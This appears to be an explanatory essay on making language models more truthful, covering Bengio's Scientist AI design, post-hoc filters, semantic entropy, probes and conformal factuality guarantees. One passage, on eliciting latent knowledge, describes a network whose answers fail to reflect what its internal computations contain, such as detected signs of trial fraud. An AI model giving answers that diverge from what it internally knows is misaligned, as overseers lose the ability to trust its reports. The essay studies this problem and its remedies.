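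Bengio and colleagues reply that many kinds of evidence constrain the meaning of a factual statement. The same words appear in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements, and a theory that gave them a special meaning in one field would take longer to state. They also argue that language is built from reusable parts, so a Predictor that learned the difference between "X" and "someone said X" in chemistry could apply it in history.

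The reply is plausible for fields that share words and causes with well-measured fields. For example, chemistry and physiology provide many measurements relevant to velarin. The reply is weaker for a concept that only one field uses, especially if everyone in that field makes the same mistake. Then "the claim is true" and "everyone believes the claim" may predict the records equally well, and more records of the same kind will not help distinguish them.

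When a statement's meaning is uncertain, Scientist AI is supposed to give a less confident answer or none. This could make it honest but not very useful in fields where meanings are uncertain. Bengio and colleagues describe their assumptions about meaning as unproven premises that need testing.

### What a perfect Predictor could still get wrong

Even a Predictor that matched P_n exactly would make mistakes. The records might be incomplete or misleading, or the prior might favour the wrong theories. Bengio and colleagues call an answer "honest" if it depends only on the prior, the range of theories and the data, and not on the effects of giving it, so an honest answer can still be false.

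A low prior could also make the system slow to accept a surprising discovery. With a prior of 0.01, it would take seven independent papers of the kind in the velarin example to raise the probability above one half. This caution would be useful if most surprising claims are wrong, but the right amount depends on how often such claims are wrong in a given field.

The paper's safety argument does not cover harm from mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation, unless they form a coordinated pattern. A wrong drug dose could therefore fall outside its guarantees. The argument also does not cover deliberate misuse or attacks that corrupt the training data.

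### Three objections

Causal knowledge often requires experiments, but the Predictor only answers questions. Suppose doctors mostly prescribe velarin to healthier patients. Low blood pressure among those patients could come from the drug or from their better health. More records of the same kind won't show which, but a randomised trial could.

Bengio and colleagues reply that people or the Scaffold can run experiments, search databases and use other tools, then give the results to the Predictor. The Predictor could therefore learn from experiments without running them itself. The 2025 paper adds that the system's probabilities could help scientists choose experiments. For example, if two theories predict the same result for one trial and different results for another, the second trial is more informative. Until somebody runs that trial, the posterior should remain divided between the two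 theories.

Exact inference is also impossible in practice. Three hundred hidden statements, each true or false, have about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations. Bengio and colleagues respond that the Explainer can select the few statements that matter for a question, and that users can demand wider safety margins when the approximation may be poor. Selecting statements makes the computation feasible, but the answer's accuracy depends on whether the Explainer finds the right ones. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the system can tell when its approximation is poor, which may be hardest when the Explainer has missed an important possibility.

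The third objection comes from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described in 2021. A network's internal calculations may contain information that its answers do not reflect. For instance, a network might detect signs of fraud in a trial but still give the trial's main claim a high probability because it never learned to connect those signs with the word "true".

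In the Scientist AI design, hidden variables are named in ordinary language, so a user can ask directly whether, for example, a trial was fraudulent. The Predictor scores each statement in an explanation, and training penalises scores that conflict with the conclusion. This should make it harder for a plausible explanation to differ from the calculation behind an answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is partial, because some information inside a network may be impossible to put into words.

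### Why the network could still be a transformer

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed". Rob Wiblin, the programme's host, said that existing network architectures and most training techniques could carry over. The Predictor could therefore be a transformer, but it would differ from a language model in what it learns to predict and what it outputs.

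The Predictor differs from a language model partly in how it is used. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would contain enough information to act as a language model. A program could query it for the probability of each possible next word in a document, then draw a word from those probabilities. Text produced this way would follow the distribution of human writing, so Kalai and colleagues' bound would apply again. The protection against fabrication comes from querying the Predictor about whether a statement is true instead of what someone would write next.

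In the 2026 design, developers would train the Predictor from scratch on contextualised data instead of converting an existing chatbot. The 2025 plan included a quicker option, which was to fine-tune an existing model to generate explanations and use it to check the actions of other AI systems. Bengio and colleagues still see a use for existing models in experiments, because fine-tuning one on contextualised data could give early evidence of whether the approach improves accuracy.

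Their paper reports no experiments, but it suggests ways to test whether factual phrasing keeps its meaning, such as rewording or translating a statement, checking contradictory statements against each other, and testing fields where the training data contained mostly claims. Another test would compare a factual question with a question about what people say. In the velarin example with two independent papers, the Predictor should give 0.31 for "Velarin lowers blood pressure in people with kidney disease" and 0.52 for "The next paper on the subject will say that it does". If it gave 0.52 for both, it would have learned to predict what people write, as a language model does.

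## Filtering a model's output after generation

A post-hoc filter is a separate check that accepts, removes or flags claims after a model has written them. Anyone can add one to an existing model, whereas Scientist AI would require training a new system from scratch.

Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false, and a filter catches 90% of the false claims but also rejects 5% of the true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, 100 are false, and 10 of those get through. Of the 900 true claims, 855 get through. Of the 865 surviving claims, 10 are false, or about 1.2%.

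This is a large improvement, but it may not be enough for a long report. If errors are independent, a report with 100 surviving claims has a 31% chance of containing no false ones. Without the filter, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000.

### How the filter's error rates combine

If a share e of claims is false, and the filter catches a share d of the false claims and rejects a share f of the true ones, the share of surviving claims that are false is:

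e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f))

The filter multiplies the odds that a claim is false by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, in this example. A second filter with the same error rates would multiply them by 0.105 again if its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, leaving about 0.12% of claims false. If both filters made the same mistakes, 1.2% would still be false.

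Results are much worse for rare facts if the model makes more errors about them and the filter catches a smaller share of those errors. If half the claims are false, and the filter catches half of those and still rejects 5% of true claims, about 34% of the claims that pass are false.

In the first example, the filter removes 45 true claims along with 90 false ones. If only 1% of the model's claims were false, the same filter would remove about 50 true claims and 9 false ones per thousand. A filter that is useful for a poor model can therefore do more harm than good for a better one.

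### Why retrying does not fix a faulty filter

A laboratory could let the model try again whenever the filter rejects an answer. Suppose only 1% of the model's attempts at a question are right, and the filter passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. In 10,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 495 wrong ones would pass, so an accepted answer has only about a 17% chance of being right (100 of 595).

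An accepted answer is equally likely to be right whether the filter accepts the first attempt or the hundredth. More attempts only make the laboratory more likely to get an accepted answer, with a 99.8% chance after 100 attempts. Retrying works in the search for formal proofs because a proof checker rejects every invalid proof.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument and tested it on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests. Expanded versions of both sets have many more, which reveal wrong solutions that passed the original tests. For example, one task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

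Solutions that passed the original tests were more often wrong when they came from weaker models. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many attempts they made.

Retrying can also increase the share of accepted answers that are wrong, because easy questions get an accepted answer early and the later attempts go to hard ones. Suppose the model is right on 90% of attempts at the easy half of the questions and on 1% of attempts at the hard half, and the filter again passes 5% of wrong answers. With one attempt per question, about 6% of accepted answers are wrong. With unlimited attempts, every question eventually gets an accepted answer, and 42% of those answers are wrong.

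Stroebl and colleagues measured this effect by giving one point for a correct solution and deducting points for a wrong one that passed. With a deduction of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they tested this way, and with a high enough deduction it was zero. At low deductions, some models benefited from many more attempts. The experiments cover only programming and models that are now old. A newer model would have a higher accuracy ceiling, but retrying would still not raise it.

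Developers also use filters to select training data. They generate many solutions and keep those that pass. Stroebl and colleagues point out that when a wrong solution passes, it enters the training data as if it were correct.

### Checking whether repeated answers agree

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described it as a way to detect hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024. In a simple version, it works as follows:

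1. The model answers the same question several times, for example ten.

2. A language model compares the answers and groups those that imply each other. "Paris" and "It's the city of Paris" go into the same group.

3. A program calculates the entropy H from the share of answers in each group, p_g:

H = −Σ p_g · ln p_g

4. If H is above a chosen threshold, the system withholds the answer.

H is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, 0.33 if nine agree and one differs, and 2.30 if all ten differ. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. Their H is 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers, so this filter would have withheld them.

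Grouping answers by meaning prevents the filter from rejecting a right answer just because the model words it in different ways. Farquhar and colleagues found that entropy computed over these groups separated right answers from wrong ones better than entropy based on exact wording.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. It can't detect an error that the model makes every time, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question has an entropy of zero, just as it would if the answer were right. In terms of the decomposition that Hägele and colleagues used, semantic entropy detects variance but not bias.

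### Reading the network's internal vectors

A probe is a small classifier that reads the vectors inside a network instead of the text it produces. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. People label a collection of statements as true or false.

2. The language model processes each statement, and a program records the vector h from one of its layers.

3. Training finds a list of weights w and a number b that make the following value close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones:

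P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

4. When the model writes a new claim, the program calculates this value and flags the claim if it is too low.

A probe takes much less compute than semantic entropy, because it uses vectors that the model has already computed and doesn't require the model to generate extra answers. But it needs access to those vectors, which companies rarely give to users of commercial models.

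Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built a classifier of this kind in 2023. According to *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, which reviews earlier detectors, it significantly outperformed methods based on the model's output probabilities.

A probe may detect something other than truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, the 2025 study that sorted questions by the popularity of their subjects, found that internal vectors mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. When the model had nothing to recall, its wrong answers had distinctive vectors and were easy to detect. When its wrong answer came from a real association, such as naming the city where a person worked instead of their birthplace, the vectors largely overlapped with those of correct answers. These errors were most common for popular subjects.

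### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Semantic entropy and probes both produce a score, but the filter also needs a threshold for removing a claim. Conformal factuality chooses this threshold from labelled examples and guarantees how often the filtered answer will be free of errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted this method from conformal prediction, an established statistical technique.

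Suppose a language model writes four claims about the hypothetical drug velarin, and a scoring method gives them 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. The claims scored 0.80 and 0.30 are false. To remove both, the filter needs a threshold of 0.80 for this answer, the score of its highest-scoring false claim. The filter removes every claim at or below that threshold, including the true claim scored 0.60.

The method uses this quantity as follows:

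1. The model answers n calibration questions. A program splits the answers into claims and scores each one, and people label each claim as true or false.

2. For each answer i, the program finds r_i, the score of the highest-scoring false claim. If there are no false claims, r_i is the lowest possible score.

3. The user chooses α, the acceptable probability that a filtered answer contains a false claim. The program sorts the values of r_i from lowest to highest and takes the one in position k as the threshold, q. Here k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

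4. For each new answer, the filter removes every claim that scores q or less, and a language model joins the rest into a text.

The proof is short. The new answer has its own value, r_new, which nobody knows because nobody has labelled its claims. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, r_new is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list. (The proof assumes that there are no ties.) The probability that it is among the k lowest is:

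k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α

In that case r_new is no higher than q, so every false claim in the new answer scores q or less and the filter removes it. With 50 calibration questions and α = 0.2, k is 41, and the filtered answer has at least a 41/51 (80.4%) probability of being free of errors.

A stricter guarantee needs more labelled answers. For a 99% guarantee, n must be at least 99. With fewer, k would be larger than n, and the filter would have to remove everything to keep the guarantee.

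The proof does not assume that the scores are accurate, so the guarantee would hold even if the program scored claims at random. But the threshold would then usually be so high that the filter removed nearly every claim. Better scores let the filter keep more true claims at the same error rate.

### How many claims the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets, and they labelled the claims themselves. Their best method for scoring a claim was to generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contained the claim. Like semantic entropy, this treats agreement between answers as a sign of truth.

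| Task | Increase in answers free of errors | Share of claims removed |
|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | from about 25% to about 80% | about half |
| Questions typed into Google | about 15 percentage points | about a quarter |
| Mathematics problems | about 15 percentage points | about a tenth |

The filter removed about half the claims from most biographies instead of deleting some biographies entirely. In a biography of a Canadian journalist, it kept the claims about his career and books but removed his date of birth and a claim about award nominations, which made the biography safer but less complete.

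Removing single claims is harder to justify in mathematics, where one step depends on another. If the filter removes the second step of a solution, the third may still be true, but a reader can no longer see why. Mohri and Hashimoto's version allows this because it only requires each surviving claim to be true. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to reasoning.

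Empty answers can make a filter seem more useful than it is, because an answer with no claims counts as free of errors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point this out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, and therefore also measured how often any claims survived filtering and whether those claims were enough to answer the question. At strict factuality targets, the filter often left nothing useful, even though the models had received reference texts containing the information they needed.

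### What the guarantee averages over

The 80% guarantee is an average over all possible calibration sets and questions, so the rate of error-free answers can be lower for some subjects. Suppose three-quarters of questions concern common subjects and the rest concern rare ones. If filtered answers are error-free 95% of the time on common subjects and 35% of the time on rare ones, the average is still 80%, but a researcher who asks only about rare subjects would get an answer with errors about two-thirds of the time.

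The guarantee also doesn't ensure that 80% of answers will be free of errors with the particular calibration set a laboratory uses. Mohri and Hashimoto split each of their datasets in half 1,000 times, setting the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. The share of answers free of errors varied with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Part of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers, but a threshold set on 25 answers would be imprecise anyway. Mohri and Hashimoto expect the variation to shrink as the calibration set grows.

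The guarantee no longer applies if the questions change after calibration. If the proportions in the example reverse, so that three-quarters of questions concern rare subjects, only 50% of answers are free of errors, even with the same threshold and model. The laboratory wouldn't notice unless it labelled some of the new answers.

A new model can have the same effect. Chen and colleagues set the threshold for Qwen3-4B, an open model, using claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had collected from GPT-4. The share of error-free answers fell below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was large for mathematics. Some scoring methods kept the share above the target, but only by removing many more true claims, and they did not consistently keep it there with other models.

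Chen and colleagues then replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones written by another model. The share of error-free answers dropped sharply as the number of false claims rose. Adding false claims to the calibration data in the same proportion restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. When the calibration data contained too few false claims, the share of error-free answers stayed well below the target, and in practice nobody knows the right proportion in advance.

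The guarantee can fail even if the questions and the model stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes systems in which several models discuss a question. A model that was calibrated while answering alone may change its answer to agree with the others after reading theirs. The calibration data does not reflect this influence, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Detecting errors without examples of errors

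Probes and conformal filters need people to label false claims, which is slow and expensive. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, by Amin Karbasi and three colleagues, studies whether a detector could learn from true statements alone. In this version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, the opponent reveals true statements one at a time, and the detector can also examine what the model can output. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right about whether the model can output a false statement.

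Karbasi and colleagues prove that the detector can succeed only if one could identify the opponent's set among the candidates, which is often impossible.

Suppose the set of true outputs could be all whole numbers from 1 upwards or, for any n, only the numbers from 1 to n. The model can output any whole number from 1 upwards. If all of these numbers are true, the model makes no errors, but if only the numbers up to 100 are true, every output above 100 is an error.

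The opponent reveals the numbers from 1 to 100 and keeps repeating them. The detector must eventually report that the model makes errors, since these may be the only true numbers. The opponent then reveals 101 and repeats the longer list until the detector reports errors again, and continues in this way forever. Every whole number turns out to be true, so the model never made an error, but the detector reported errors infinitely often. (The paper's own example, in which the candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, does not work. The greatest common divisor of the numbers revealed so far eventually identifies the set.)

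Labelled errors make detection possible for any countable set of candidates. In this version, the opponent goes through all statements and labels each one true or false. The detector reports an error as soon as it finds a statement labelled false that the model can output. It never raises a false alarm, and if the model can output a falsehood, it eventually finds one.

This detector only recognises falsehoods that somebody has already labelled, so the theorem has little bearing on new claims. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labels a reliable detector would need. The impossibility result also rules out only perfect detection in the worst case, so a detector trained only on true statements could still catch many errors.

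*The Energy of Falsehood* (Gautam, Talreja and Jha, 2026) tests claims with a diffusion language model trained on 20,000 true claims. The method adds noise to a claim, has the model reconstruct it, and uses a second model to check whether the reconstruction contradicts the original. If a claim gives the wrong date for an event, the reconstruction should move the date towards the right one. The second model is an existing contradiction classifier, so the system as a whole was not trained only on true statements.

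On 1,000 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the method rated a random false claim as more suspicious than a random true one 64% of the time (chance is 50%). Combining it with another classifier raised this to 72.5%, but that classifier alone reached 71.0%, and 1,000 claims are too few to show that so small a difference is real. On harder claims that combine facts from several articles, the combination reached only 56.6%. A filter this weak would have to remove a large share of true claims to catch most of the false ones.

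### Using a validity check during training

Checking outputs can also help train the model. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) study a learner that trains on valid examples and can query an oracle about whether any output is invalid. The learner's coverage of the real data should match that of the best error-free model in a given family, and it should almost never produce invalid output.

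Finding an error-free model in the family can take a very large number of questions. Suppose each model in a family outputs 0 half the time and one other number, between 1 and a million, the rest of the time. All the real data are zeros, and only one of the other million numbers is valid. To find the model that makes no errors, the learner would have to ask whether a number is valid roughly half a million times on average. A model with a filter can instead always output 0, which also avoids errors and covers all the real data, though no model in the family does this on its own.

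Hanneke and colleagues give a general method:

1. Choose the model in the family that best fits the valid examples and cannot produce any of the invalid outputs found so far.

2. Sample outputs from this model and ask the oracle about each one.

3. If none is invalid, stop and use this model. Otherwise, add the invalid outputs to the list and return to step 1.

4. If no model has passed after a set number of rounds, pick one of the models from these rounds at random and add a filter. The filter accepts an output if at least one model from a later round could also produce it. Otherwise, it replaces the output with a known valid example.

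In the example with a million numbers, models from different rounds all produce 0 but differ in the other number they produce, so the filter keeps only 0. The finished system doesn't need the oracle, because it compares its models with each other. In general, the number of oracle questions needed during training grows only polynomially with the required accuracy and with the logarithm of the number of models in the family.

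This result makes the choice between a truthful design and a filter less clear-cut, because the best system that training can find may include a filter. But the theorem assumes an oracle that can judge any output correctly. A program can check whether code compiles, but not whether most new scientific claims are true.

### When a filter can replace a better design

A filter that uses a sound checker can replace a truthful design for the claims that the checker covers. A sound checker passes no false claims, however unreliable the model is. A proof checker comes close to this for formal statements, although someone still has to confirm that each statement has the intended meaning.

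A filter that checks claims against an independent source of evidence still makes mistakes, but they are mostly unrelated to the model's. For example, looking up a reference in a catalogue can work as well for an obscure paper as for a famous one, if the catalogue contains both. Consider a model whose claims about rare facts are false half the time, and a filter that rejects 5% of the true ones. If the filter catches 90% of the false claims, 9.5% of the claims that pass are false, compared with 34% if it catches only half. Even at the lower rate, a report with 100 such claims would almost certainly contain an error.

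Chen and colleagues' experiments support the use of outside evidence. On mathematics problems, giving the scoring model a reference text let the filter keep more true claims. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim matched or outperformed much larger language models asked to rate each claim. Each call to the small model took about a thirtieth of the computation needed for a call to one of the larger models. Chen and colleagues assumed that the reference text was relevant and correct, but a real system would also make errors when searching for evidence.

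A filter can't replace a better design if it makes the same errors as the generator. If both learned the same false association from the same text, the generator will output it confidently and the filter will pass it. Using another company's model as the filter only partly avoids this, because different models often make the same errors. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient filter outside a model can reliably block all harmful content in the worst case.

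New scientific conclusions are the hardest to filter, because there may be no proof to check and no source to consult. Experts did not support about 42% of the synthesis statements they checked in the Kosmos reports. To reduce that share to 5% of the remaining statements, a filter would have to catch about 93% of the unsupported statements while wrongly rejecting only 5% of the supported ones. A filter that accurate would probably need evidence as good as the experts had.

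Even a perfect filter can only remove false claims; it cannot supply true ones that the model never proposes. When Sadi and colleagues asked Pythia and Mamba 200 obscure questions, each model answered three correctly. With a perfect filter, either model would answer those three and leave 197 blank. Retrying would recover only answers that the model sometimes gets right. For the rest, developers would have to train the model better or give it access to a source that contains the answer.
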